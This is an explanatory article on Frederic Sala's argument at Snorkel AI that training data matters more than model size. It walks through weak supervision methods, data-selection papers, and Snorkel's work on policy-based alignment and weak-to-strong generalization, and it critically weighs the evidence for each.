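# Frederic Sala's case for data-centric AI at Snorkel AI

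## Sala, Snorkel AI and how programmatic labeling works (to 2022)

Frederic Sala is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the chief scientist of Snorkel AI, a company that builds data for training and evaluating AI systems. In posts, talks and interviews, he argues that an AI system's reliability depends more on how its data is chosen and labeled than on the size of its model. This view is part of data-centric AI, an approach that improves a system mainly by working on its data while keeping the model roughly fixed. Model-centric AI mainly changes the model's design, size or training method instead.

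The methods behind Sala's argument grew out of the expense of labeling training data. A supervised model learns from examples labeled with the right answer, such as whether a comment is spam or whether a sentence reports that a gene causes a disease. People have to supply those labels, which is expensive when the task requires a geneticist or a lawyer. Snorkel began as a Stanford research project on using short programs to generate the labels instead.

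### Sala's two posts and what Snorkel sells

Sala finished a doctorate in electrical engineering at UCLA in 2016 and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, where his own page connects him with Christopher Ré's Hazy Research group. In an interview on his arrival in Wisconsin, published by UW-Madison Computer Sciences (2021), he traced his interests to information theory. He had worked on protecting stored data from noise, noticed that much of the data was noisy to begin with, and started to ask when the noise matters. He also raised a question that runs through his later work, about how reliable a system is when its builders lack "tons of labeled data" but have side information they can express in some other way.

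His start at Snorkel is harder to date. The biography under a post he wrote for the company in May 2022 mentioned only his university job. An undated notice for his seminar talk, *Efficiently Constructing Datasets for Diverse Datatypes*, lists him as a research scientist at Snorkel AI. By July 2024, the company's speaker page listed him as chief scientist. No notice of that appointment has been found, but it probably came after May 2022. He still holds both the Snorkel and university jobs.

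Researchers from the Stanford AI Lab founded the company in 2019, Deutscher (2026) reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. One of them, Alex Ratner, had been Ré's doctoral student and is now chief executive. The first product, Snorkel Flow, was software that customers used to label their own data. With it, the company reached a valuation of $1 billion in August 2021, when Vanian (2021) reported an $85 million funding round in *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion for its A.I. skills*. Snorkel changed its business in 2025 and now sells finished datasets, which tens of thousands of human experts help to write. It also sells scoring criteria for judging a model's answers and simulated workplaces in which a model can practice. In September 2026 Snorkel AI (2026) announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Ratner put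 annualized revenue at $375 million that week, Deutscher reported.

Sala argues in public for what his employer sells. Customers who believed larger models would make careful data unnecessary would have little reason to buy from Snorkel. He was already writing papers on weak supervision with Ratner and Ré in 2019, so the job did not create his opinion. But it does affect how much weight to give each piece of evidence. In a post on the company's site, the author chooses the comparison and can leave out the numbers, whereas Sala's conference papers describe baselines and failures in enough detail for a reader to dispute them.

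### Data-centric AI as an idea and as a conference

Ré describes how the idea developed in Hazy Research's *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data-Centric AI*, an essay he calls biased. From about 2016, members of his lab gave talks claiming that models were becoming commodities and that training data would drive progress. Most researchers treated a dataset as something to download, but engineers knew it was the product of a messy process, and Ré's group concluded that this process could be engineered and programmed. As evidence, he estimated "in round numbers" that on benchmarks after 2017, new ways of feeding data to models (such as using altered copies of training examples) had added about ten points of accuracy, while new models had added a few tenths of a point. The estimate covers a period before very large language models.

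Snorkel AI named its annual free online conference The Future of Data-Centric AI. Snorkel AI's *The Future of Data-Centric AI* (2021) announced the first, a one-day event on September 28, 2021, with Ratner, Ré and the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng among the speakers. The second took place on August 3 and 4, 2022. Snorkel AI's *Free Virtual Event Will Feature Speakers from Apple, Bloomberg, Citi, Ford, Google* (2022) advertised more than 60 speakers, and Snorkel AI's *The Future of Data-Centric AI 2022 day 2 highlights* (2022) reported over 40 sessions and thousands of attendees. Ratner used the event to present programmatic labeling as the bridge between practical use and the broad knowledge of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The third conference took place in June 2023. The blogger sujitpal (2023), who attended it, reported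 in *Future of Data Centric AI* that some presentations centered on Snorkel Flow and also mentioned Snorkel's ability to connect with foundation models. Snorkel AI has a speaker page for Sala, but it names no session. No title, year, recording or transcript of a talk by him at any of the three events has been found, so it is unknown whether he spoke or what he said. Sala and Ramya Korlakai Vinayak (2022) did give a tutorial on building datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

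### From labeling functions to a trained model

Weak supervision is training on labels combined from several cheap and error-prone sources. In his introduction to it, *Weak Supervision Modeling, Explained* (KDnuggets, May 2022), Sala stresses the middle of the four-step process, where software merges the sources' conflicting votes into one label.

First, someone who knows the subject writes labeling functions, small programs that look at a data point and either vote on its label or abstain. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence states that a gene causes a disease. One function looks up the gene and disease in an existing database, so it labels few sentences but is usually right about them. Another applies a rule of thumb and labels many more sentences, but makes more mistakes. The option to abstain is important. For example,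 an analyst searching television news for interviews with Bernie Sanders can write a function that votes yes when the captions contain Sanders's name. The function should abstain when the name is absent, because nobody repeats it throughout an interview.

Second, every function runs on all the unlabeled data, producing a table with one row per data point and one column per function. Each cell holds +1, −1 or 0 for an abstention. Third, a label model, a statistical model that estimates each function's accuracy, merges each row into a single probability. Fourth, an ordinary machine learning model, called the end model, trains on those probabilities. It takes the full text or image as input, so it can label points on which every function abstained and pick up patterns that nobody wrote into a function. In one of the tests described below, the functions identified television commercials by signs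 such as the black frames before and after them. The end model, a deep network, learned subtler visual cues and scored 92.3, compared with 88.4 for the label model alone.

Programmatic labeling uses experts' rules, written as labeling functions, to label data at scale. Its commercial appeal is that the labels are easier to revise. When a definition changes, a team can edit a few functions and rerun them instead of relabeling all the data by hand.

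Ratner and colleagues, a group that did not include Sala, supplied the theory in 2016. They assumed that each function has a fixed chance of voting and a fixed chance of being right when it votes, and they searched for the chances that best explained the observed pattern of votes. They proved that, under certain conditions, the end model's error shrinks with the number of *unlabeled* examples at the same rate at which ordinary training improves with labeled ones. This is a strong result because unlabeled text is nearly free, but it depends on demanding conditions. One of them requires that the votes carry all the information about the true label that the input features contain. If that held exactly, the end model could not improve on a perfect label model, and improving on the label model is a large part of the reason for training it.

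Ratner and colleagues tested the label model on three existing systems for extracting facts from news and scientific papers. In each, programmers had arranged the labeling rules in a chain where the first rule to apply set the label, and tuning the chain had often taken weeks. Ratner and colleagues kept the rules but replaced the chain with a label model. This raised the F1 score, which measures out of 100 how well a system finds true cases without raising false alarms, by 2.34 points on average. On the news task, one version rose from 35.10 to 37.02, which would have won a 2014 competition but was still far from reliable. They also ran a hackathon where a handful of bioinformatics researchers, with no labeled training data, took under eight hours to build a disease tagger that scored within 10 F1 points of a conventionally supervised one.

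A year later, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) described the open-source system that gave the company its name. In the paper's user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than with hand labeling, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% higher than that of models trained on seven hours of hand labels. Models built with Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-curated training sets.

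### Finding the best source without an answer key

The third step is puzzling because it requires measuring each source's accuracy without knowing any true labels. The 2016 method did this by repeated numerical adjustment, which is slow. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which Sala wrote with five others, presents a faster method that solves for the accuracies directly, three sources at a time, and builds it into a system called FlyingSquid.

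Y is the unknown true label, either +1 or −1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the votes of two sources. The product λ₁Y is +1 when the first source is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is 2p₁ − 1, where p₁ is the chance that the source is right. This average is the source's accuracy parameter, a₁, which is 0 for a source that flips a coin and 1 for a perfect source. Because Y² is always 1, λ₁λ₂ equals (λ₁Y)(λ₂Y), and if the two sources make their errors independently, the average of λ₁λ₂ is a₁a₂. That average reflects how often the two sources agree, so it can be computed from the votes without knowing the true label. Two sources give one equation with two unknowns, while three sources form three pairs and so give three equations with three unknowns.

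Suppose the two classes are equally common and three sources, which never abstain, are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time in either class, with independent errors. Their accuracy parameters are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The analyst knows none of this and sees only votes. Over a large dataset the first and second sources agree on 62% of points, so the average product of their votes is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The first and third give 0.12, and the second and third give 0.08. The first source's parameter is then

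a₁ = √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = √0.36 = 0.6,

which translates back to an accuracy of 80%. The same division with the terms exchanged gives 0.4 and 0.2 for the others.

Three sources that were wrong 80%, 70% and 60% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as three that were right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, so the method has to assume that the sources are on average better than chance. It also needs a good deal of data. With 100 points, the sampling error on the figure of 0.08 is about 0.1, which is larger than the figure; with 10,000 points, it falls to about 0.01. The method also overestimates the accuracy of sources that share their mistakes, unless the user specifies which ones depend on each other.

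With the accuracies in hand, the label model weighs the votes. For independent sources and balanced classes the right weight is the logarithm of the odds of being correct, ln(p/(1 − p)), which comes to 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. If the first source votes yes and the other two vote no, the yes side has 1.39 and the no side 1.26 (1.25 before rounding the weights). The best source narrowly outvotes the other two, and a simple majority would have gone the other way. The four possible patterns look like this:

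| Pattern of votes | Share of data points | Probability that the first source is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 36% | 93% |
| Only the third dissents | 26% | 86% |
| Only the second dissents | 20% | 72% |
| The first stands alone | 18% | 53% |

In this example the weighted vote always sides with the first source and is right 80% of the time, against 78.8% for the majority vote. The gain looks small, and an analyst who already knew which source was best could have matched it by using that source alone, but nobody knew. The probabilities in the last column matter more than the extra point of accuracy, because the end model trains on them and learns far more from a label at 93% than from one at 53%, which is almost uninformative.

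On real data the benefit varies widely. Fu and colleagues tested FlyingSquid on three standard text tasks and four video tasks, and compared its end model with one trained on a small hand-labeled set and one trained on majority votes. The F1 scores were:

| Task | Small hand-labeled set | Majority vote | FlyingSquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses named in news | 20.4 | 19.3 | 49.6 |
| Spam comments | 91.5 | 88.3 | 92.3 |
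| Weather sentiment | 74.6 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Sanders interviews | 80.0 | 58.0 | 91.9 |
| Commercials | 90.9 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| Tennis rallies | 57.6 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| Basketball videos | 26.8 | 8.1 | 37.9 |

End models trained on FlyingSquid's labels beat those trained on majority votes by about 30 points or more on the spouses, interviews and basketball tasks, and by four points or fewer on the rest. Positive cases make up between 3% and 12% of the data in those three tasks, compared with about a third to a half in the others. Part of the reason may be that the label model receives the class balance as an input, which a majority vote ignores. For a customer with balanced classes and decent rules, a majority vote would have done nearly as well.

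The method's other advantage is speed. Fitting the label model for the basketball task took about a tenth of a second. A method for video from an earlier paper that Sala also co-wrote took more than four minutes and reached almost the same final score. At the new method's speed, a user can change a rule and see new labels at once. Estimating the accuracies uses no labels, but Fu and colleagues tuned the settings of their models on hand-labeled development sets of 50 to 9,479 examples.

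### Sala's 2022 proposal: labeling functions that nobody writes

Programmatic labeling assumes that someone can write the labeling functions. Few people can write rules in terms of raw pixels, and in some fields experts who could state the rules are as scarce as experts who could label the data. Sala addressed this problem in Snorkel AI's *Auto LF generation* (May 31, 2022), a post whose approach follows Snuba, a 2018 system by Paroma Varma and Ré.

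He proposes labeling a small number of points by hand, around 100 in his examples, and using them to train many tiny models, each of which then serves as a labeling function. He raises the objection that anyone who has labels could train the end model on them directly. He answers that 100 labels are too few for a good full-sized model but may be enough for a very small one that captures a single aspect of the data, and that the label model can then combine the outputs of many such small models.

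Tiny models do badly on raw pixels, so Sala first passes each image through a large pretrained model, such as CLIP, and works with the numerical summary it produces. He then trains a large and varied pool of candidate models, such as small decision trees or logistic regressions, each on only one or two features of that summary. With so few hand-labeled points, a single well-placed example can move a model's dividing line a long way, so he recommends active learning, in which an algorithm picks the points most worth labeling.

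Sala finds selecting from the pool the most interesting part. Selecting for accuracy alone favors near-identical models that label only the easy points, and a label model learns nothing from functions that never disagree. He therefore balances accuracy against diversity and coverage (the share of the data on which the functions vote). He adds that the label model works best when the functions' errors are independent, the assumption that made the three-source calculation possible.

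The post uses the basketball videos again as evidence. A chart compares models trained on all the true labels, on the hand-written functions from the 2020 paper, and on Snuba's automatic functions, which were made from 100 labels. The automatic functions come close to full supervision, while the hand-written ones fall far behind. Sala acknowledges that he chose a case in which the human rules are particularly noisy, so the chart shows that the technique can improve on a bad set of rules, but not how it compares with a good one. The chart also omits a plain model trained on the same 100 labels and the same pretrained summaries, which is the comparison needed to address his own objection. Without it, a reader cannot tell how much of the success comes from weak supervision and how much from the pretrained model.

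Three months later, Sala's university group released a benchmark for methods of this kind, again with a budget of 100 labels. *AutoWS-Bench-101* (Roberts, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents the benchmark as a response to the difficulty of constructing labeling functions.

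## The argument that data matters more than model size (2022–2024, and later tests)

The benchmark included the comparison missing from Sala's chart. Roberts and nine coauthors, with Sala listed last, gave 100 labeled examples from each of ten tasks to automatic labeling methods such as Snuba, and the same examples to a plain logistic regression. They also tested CLIP without any labels, since it can sort photographs by matching each one to the class name that fits best. They found that in many settings the automatic methods needed input from a foundation model to beat the simple baselines.

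That help was uneven. GOGGLES, which groups similar examples and then uses the labels to name the groups, correctly labeled 17% of the photographs in one ten-class dataset using raw pixels and 54% using CLIP's output. On handwritten digits whose pixels the researchers had scrambled, switching to CLIP cut its accuracy from 38% to 14%, barely above guessing. Roberts and colleagues concluded that foundation models help these methods only on tasks close to the models' training data. So by August 2022, Sala's own group had found that weak supervision often depended on the large models that might replace it.

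### The objection from scale and an early reply

Many of the tasks in the early weak supervision papers, such as spotting spam or sorting documents by topic, needed a custom training set because no existing model could do them. A large language model can now do many of them from a written instruction. If each new generation of models can do more of these tasks, a company that spends months labeling data for today's model might do better to wait for the next one.

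In their October 2022 essay *Foundation Models are Entering their Data-Centric Era*, Ré and Arora conceded much of this. They wrote that people were using foundation models without any task-specific training data, often before they knew quite what they wanted. They also recalled that deep learning had already automated one kind of expert work, designing input features by hand, partly because people were bad at it.

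Ré and Arora's reply extended an older claim from Ré's lab to foundation models. The claim was that models become commodities and data does not. Most models learn from public data, so they may know nothing about a particular company's problem. Ré and Arora also pointed to scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of its training data. These formulas count tokens (words or pieces of words), not how much information the tokens carry. They therefore predicted that better-chosen data would produce smaller and better models. They called much of the essay conjecture, and their main evidence supports only part of it. An open model had beaten OpenAI's model, which was 30 times larger, on standard benchmarks. However, the smaller model did this by answering several versions of each prompt and combining the answers statistically, with no change to its training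 data. They added that small models still did poorly on facts, which larger models had memorized.

Weak supervision also faced a criticism that did not depend on very large models. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on just 50 correct labels matched or beat some weak supervision methods on many benchmark datasets. Fifty labels are usually easy to get, and users of weak supervision may need that many anyway to tune their systems. In response, *Stronger Than You Think* introduces a benchmark of more realistic tasks, which implies that the older ones were a poor guide to when weak supervision is worth the trouble.

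### Sala's post of June 2023

Sala's first post on large language models in this period, Snorkel AI's *The future of large language models is faster and more robust* (2023), was about computation rather than data. He argued that the models are powerful but require too much computation. Most of them rely on attention, which compares every token in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. He called research on making attention more efficient or replacing it "perhaps the most important research on foundation models today".

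His examples came mainly from Ré's group. FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention but avoids storing the full table of comparisons in the slow part of a chip's memory, which made it more than seven times faster in a test on GPT-2. Other projects replaced attention with designs borrowed from signal processing. A language model built with one of these, H3, had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and ran nearly 2.5 times as fast as comparable models. Another design, Hyena, was 100 times faster on sequences of 100,000 tokens.

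All of this is model-centric work by the definitions used here. The post is evidence that Sala still thought model design mattered, but it does not support the claim that data matters more than model size. His March 2024 post is more relevant to that claim.

### Skill-it: choosing the mix of training data

That post, *How Skill-it! enables faster, better LLM training*, introduced Snorkel's readers to a method from a 2023 NeurIPS paper, *Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models*. Chen, Roberts and colleagues started from the observation that students learn some subjects faster when the topics come in a particular order, and they suspected that language models do too. Sala is the sixth of the paper's seven authors and Ré the last.

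They define a skill as a behavior with its own set of data, where training on part of the set improves the model on the rest. One skill is a prerequisite of another if a model trained on both needs no more data in total to learn the second than a model trained on the second alone. For instance, a model learned to write questions in Spanish better from an equal mix of question writing and question answering in Spanish and English than from Spanish question writing alone. Its loss (the error in predicting the next token) was 4.1% lower, although it saw only a quarter as much Spanish question-writing data.

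Skill-it begins by training the model briefly on each skill and recording how much the loss on every other skill changes. The results form a table A, in which Aᵢⱼ is the help that skill i gives to skill j. Training then proceeds in rounds. After each round the method measures the current loss Lⱼ on every skill and sets skill i's share of the next round's data in proportion to

exp(η × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Lⱼ),

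where η controls how sharply the mix reacts. (The full version adds up the losses from the last few rounds.) A skill gets more data when the model is still bad at it, or bad at something it helps with.

Suppose addition helps with multiplication at strength 0.5, multiplication does not help with addition, each skill helps itself at strength 1, and η is 1. The opening mix uses only the table, so the shares are proportional to e^1.5 and e^1, or 62% addition and 38% multiplication. If the loss on addition later falls to 0.1 while the loss on multiplication is still 1, the exponents become 0.6 and 1, and addition's share drops to 40%. Without the link between the skills, it would be 29%.

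Chen and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles that give clues such as "r = 1, y = not r" and ask for the value of one letter. Each of five skills corresponds to a position in the chain of clues. Random sampling from a deliberately lopsided dataset reached 62.1% average accuracy, and Skill-it reached 99.3%. But giving the five skills equal shares reached 98.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from identifying and balancing the skills rather than from the changing mix. Extra computing alone did not explain the gain over random sampling, which still failed when trained for the additional steps that Skill-it had used to build its table.

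The method also needs a good way to divide the data. Sorting one set of instructions by type produced a table in which almost every skill helped every other, so random sampling works about as well as anything there. Sorting legal documents by source produced a table in which almost no skill helped any other, so there were almost no prerequisites to exploit.

The most realistic test used RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens from seven sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. Chen and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a trillion tokens and trained it further. Their headline result is that the model had a higher average score on eight benchmarks after 1 billion tokens of Skill-it's mix (64.4) than after 3 billion tokens drawn equally from the seven sources (64.3). The mix was fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test the changing mix.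 Building the table took 1 billion tokens of training for each source, 7 billion in total, while the mix saved only 2 billion. In the title of his post, Sala promises "faster, better" training, but on RedPajama the paper shows hardly any improvement in quality and, once the table is counted, no saving in computing.

### Alchemist: a model that writes labeling functions

The objection from scale is strongest where a language model can label the data directly. In *The ALCHEmist* (2024), Huang, Cao and two colleagues, including Sala as last author, accepted that a model can do this and looked for a cheaper way to use it. Labeling 7,569 medical documents one at a time with GPT-4 cost over $1,200, while having GPT-4 write ten short programs to label such documents cost $0.70.

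The user describes the task, lists the classes and specifies the form of the function, including a value to return when it cannot assign a class. The model then writes ten labeling functions, often based on keywords. The rest is ordinary weak supervision, with a small network as the end model. Unlike labels that a language model assigns one by one, the programs are easy to inspect and revise.

In the main experiment GPT-3.5 either labeled every item or wrote the ten programs. The programs cost less than one cent per task. Scores are out of 100, for the small network at the end:

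| Task | Cost of labeling every item | Score with item labels | Score with programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | $0.10 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Text-message spam | $0.24 | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| Yelp reviews | $3.87 | 84.5 | 57.5 |
| Film reviews | $3.40 | 73.7 | 66.2 |
| Medical abstracts | $1.94 | 31.1 | 34.6 |
| Cancer papers | $15.93 | 71.6 | 96.8 |
| Financial news | $0.20 | 64.1 | 66.0 |
| French book reviews | $0.64 | 61.1 | 69.0 |

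Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.9% and a roughly 500-fold reduction in cost. The 12.9% is the average relative gain on the five tasks where the programs did better. Over all eight tasks, the average gain is about 2.7%, and most of that comes from the cancer papers. The cost reduction saved about $26 in total in this experiment, which is too little to matter to most companies. It matters more with expensive models or very large datasets.

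Keyword rules tend to struggle with film and restaurant reviews, since a reviewer can pan a film without using any obviously negative word. Using a better model, GPT-4, to write the Yelp programs raised the score considerably, to 82, compared with 76 for rules written by people. This complicates the argument that data matters more than models, because the better labels came from a better model.

When GPT-4o was asked for a program to tell land birds from water birds, it wrote one that compared the amounts of green and blue in the picture, so its answer depended on the background instead of the bird. Alchemist therefore adds a step for images. The language model first names useful features, such as the type of foot, and CLIP scores each picture for them before the program classifies it. With one version of CLIP, this raised accuracy on the hardest group of birds to 47%, from 34% when using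 CLIP directly, but overall accuracy fell from 90% to 80%.

### What an experiment with a fixed model can show

DataComp, a competition in selecting training data, isolates the effect of data better than any of these experiments. The organizers fix the model, the training procedure and the tests, and entrants in the filtering track decide only which image–caption pairs to keep. *Multimodal Data Curation via Object Detection and Filter Ensembles* (Huang, Shin and colleagues, 2024; Sala is last of five authors) describes the 2023 entry from Sala's group. The group built various filters with an object detector, then used weak supervision to combine their decisions. The entry beat the best baseline by 4% and led the small-scale track when the paper was written. On the medium-scale track, combining existing filters in the same way gave a 4.2% improvement.

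Results like this establish that data matters when the model stays the same. They cannot show that data matters *more* than size, because size never changes. To compare the two, a researcher has to vary both and relate the gains to their costs. None of these papers set out to do so, but Chen and colleagues come close in an appendix, where they repeat a test on 23 kinds of language task with a model about ten times larger. The average losses were:

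| Model | Random sampling | Skill-it |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 2.173 | 2.103 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 1.985 | 1.883 |

The larger model did better with randomly sampled data than the smaller one did with data selected by Skill-it. Moving to the larger model lowered the loss by about 0.19 under random sampling, while Skill-it lowered it by 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.10 on the larger. The comparison is rough, since the larger model was also trained on four times as many examples and with different settings. It also needed about 40 times the computation per step, so data selection may still have produced more improvement for the computation used. Skill-it helped the larger model at least as much as the smaller one, which suggests that the gains from size and data selection add up here. That fits the reply that scaling depends on data, but it does not support ranking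 data above size.

### Later tests: Grad-Mimic and Curation-Bench

Two later papers continue this work. Snorkel AI's page on Sala lists both among his research, although he signed them with his university affiliation.

Grad-Mimic uses a finished model to judge data for a new one. Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*, note that companies often release a model's weights but keep its training data private. Each training example pushes the new model's weights in some direction. If −g is that push and v is the direction from the new model's weights to those of the finished model, the example's score is

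⟨−g, v⟩ / ‖v‖,

the part of the push that points toward the finished model. During training, examples with high scores count for more. Afterwards the method turns each step's scores into keep-or-discard votes and merges them with Snorkel's aggregation method to produce a filter. Sala is one of five authors, and the first author did the work during an internship at Apple.

On six image datasets with 60% label noise, Grad-Mimic averaged 73.0% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 71.9% for the best rival method. The finished model in that test had learned from clean labels, which is a considerable advantage. In a larger test on web images, Grad-Mimic cut training steps by 20.7%. A user who borrows a public model gets this saving at almost no cost, but it comes partly from what someone else already paid to train that model.

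Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested whether AI coding agents can do the selecting themselves. Sala is sixth of eight authors. Their benchmark, Curation-Bench, adopts DataComp's rule of fixing everything except the data, but lets an agent try a selection, see the test scores and try again. In the main task an agent had ten attempts to pick 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 for training a model that answers questions about images. The average scores on eight benchmarks were:

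| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.8 |
| 10,000 examples at random | 31.9 |
| 10,000 chosen by ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS, a published method | 33.6 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code | 33.7 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code, told to adapt published methods | 34.0 (best session 34.9) |
| 100,000 examples at random | 33.7 |
| 200,000 examples at random | 34.0 |
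| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

The agents matched strong published methods, mostly by adjusting one idea. In a typical session, Claude Code balanced the sources of the data on its first attempt and spent most of the rest changing the proportions. Only 27% of its attempts moved to a new kind of method. Giving it a list of strategies raised that to 43% but did not improve the best score. Requiring it to adapt a published method at every attempt raised it to 67% and produced the best selection, which kept the examples that were hardest for the model, then removed the very hardest as probable errors. In the best session, this selection beat published methods that used ten times as much data, a result Kang and colleagues emphasize, but the average, 34.0, was slightly below the two published methods they compared it with. The judgments about what counted as a new method came from Claude Opus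 4.7, which also powered Claude Code in these tests, and the finding applies to the agents available in spring 2026.

The agent's search also requires extra training. Its ten attempts at 10,000 examples each take about as much training as one run on 100,000 random examples, and both scored 33.7. Someone who needs one model and has plenty of decent data would therefore do as well with the longer run. The agent did better on DataComp's small-scale track, where the pool consists of image–caption pairs from the web. Its selection scored 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the best existing filter and 0.134 for training on everything. The most likely explanation is the quality of the pool. Much of a raw web crawl is worth throwing away, whereas the 665,000 examples in the other test came from a collection that people had already assembled for training.

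## Alignment as a data problem: company policies and weak-to-strong generalization (2024–2025)

In 2024 Sala and his colleagues at Snorkel extended the argument about data to alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Sala wrote *Walking safely before building flying saucer seatbelts*, a Snorkel AI post of May 20, with five coauthors, including Ratner and Varma. The flying saucers stand for superalignment, the effort to ensure that future AI systems more capable than people still follow human goals. Sala and his coauthors call this a worthy goal, but they see enterprise alignment, which means making a model follow one organization's policies and rules, as the pressing problem and would work on it first.

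The six authors identify preference data as the main obstacle. Developers train a model's behavior on this data, which consists of pairs of responses marked as better and worse. Developers of general chatbots had paid large numbers of outside workers to rate responses. The six authors argue that most organizations cannot afford this, and that it leaves out the organization's own experts. They propose turning the experts' rules into programs that generate the preference data.

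A month later Sala explained the problem on his own in Snorkel AI's *AI alignment made simple* (2024), a summary of his half of a webinar. He defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems operate consistently with human and societal values, ideals and instructions, and offers "helpful, honest, and harmless" as a simple guideline. Enterprise alignment applies this idea within an organization, where the standards come from company goals, industry ethics and regulation. These standards can conflict. An assistant that follows an insurer's rules perfectly will treat claimants unfairly if the rules are unfair, a problem Sala does not discuss.

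Sala names two obstacles. Company policies change often, and each change may force a team to start labeling from scratch. The work also takes up experts' scarce time, and companies often cannot outsource it. Outside workers may lack the knowledge, privacy rules may keep the data in-house, and even well-trained workers may not share the preferences of the company's users. Sala proposes programmatic labeling, but the only results are in the joint post, not in his own.

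### How Snorkel turned policies into training data

The process starts with a written policy, such as a rule that financial analysts should not give information to some clients and withhold it from others. Experts and engineers build a template generator, a program that produces many synthetic requests, some acceptable under the policy and some not. For this rule, an unacceptable request might ask the chatbot to tell one favored client about a rating change early. Each request comes with an explanation that tells the model why it is acceptable or not. The team then uses a taxonomy, a structured list of categories, to vary the requests. When a policy changes, the team can run the revised document through the same pipeline.

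This method is programmatic, but as described it is not weak supervision. The program generates each request to be either acceptable or unacceptable, so its label is already known and a label model has no conflicting votes to merge.

Snorkel trained its chatbots on this data with a combination of two published methods, ORPO and SPIN. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced ORPO, which trains a model on the preferred answers and adds a small penalty when the odds of producing the rejected answers are too high by comparison. It needs the penalty because training on preferred answers alone can make rejected ones more likely too. ORPO does this in a single stage, without the frozen second copy of the model that many other methods require.

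*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN. The model answers the prompts in a training set, then learns to prefer the set's reference answers to its own. The improved model repeats the process, ideally until its answers are indistinguishable from the references. The post does not explain how Snorkel combined the methods, but they fit together because SPIN produces the rejected answers that ORPO needs.

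Snorkel AI reports three cases, each of which took under five hours of data work. The starting levels below follow from the reported gains.

| Chatbot | What Snorkel measured | Start | Gain in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | Proper responses to non-compliant requests | about 78% | 20.7 | 99% |
| Car insurance | Rejection of invalid claims | about 86% | 12.3 | 98% |
| Healthcare | Adherence to the provider's policies | not given | nearly 20 | not given |

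If these figures are right, the financial chatbot went from mishandling about 22 of every 100 non-compliant requests to mishandling one. That would be a large practical improvement for a few hours' work. But the post gives no test-set sizes, so the uncertainty around the 99% figure is unknown. With one failure in 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%. With ten failures in 1,000, the range would be roughly 98% to 99.5%. The post also omits the name of the base model, who or what scored the answers, and whether the test requests came from the same templates as the training requests. If they did, the scores may be a poor guide to how the chatbot would handle requests that real customers phrase differently. No outside group has replicated the results.

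Two other omissions make the comparison hard to interpret. Snorkel does not say whether the financial chatbot still answers compliant requests, though for insurance it reports "virtually no impact on valid claims". This matters because a chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly on non-compliant requests. Snorkel also does not say whether the "off-the-shelf solution" it used for comparison had the policy in its instructions. Pasting the policy into the prompt is the simplest alternative to training, and a company would want to know how well it works.

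Hong and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the effect of better preference data. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with the same settings on a public preference dataset and on a cleaned version of similar size. Cleaning the data raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 87.9% to 91.4%. On a harder version of the benchmark, against GPT-4, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 12.2%, within the margin of error.

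### Overlap density: when a weak teacher can train a strong student

Enterprise alignment relies on experts who can recognize a right answer. Superalignment has to deal with tasks on which nobody can. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study this problem at OpenAI using existing models. A small model stands in for the human supervisor. It learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, mistakes included, and a much larger model trains on those labels. In weak-to-strong generalization, the larger model comes to outperform its teacher. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

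(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge and that the weak labels only need to draw it out. Results were particularly poor on ChatGPT's preference data, the task closest to alignment.

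Burns and colleagues mostly looked for better training methods, while Shin, Cooper and Sala studied the data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), they argue that weak-to-strong generalization is made possible by overlap density, the share of data points that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can learn, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can. In Snorkel AI's *Weak supervision for non-categorical applications + superalignment* (2024), Changho Shin, who did his doctorate under Sala, gives the example of a child who recognizes a car by its wheels and an adult who also knows the body shape, headlights and windshield, and so can recognize a car without wheels.

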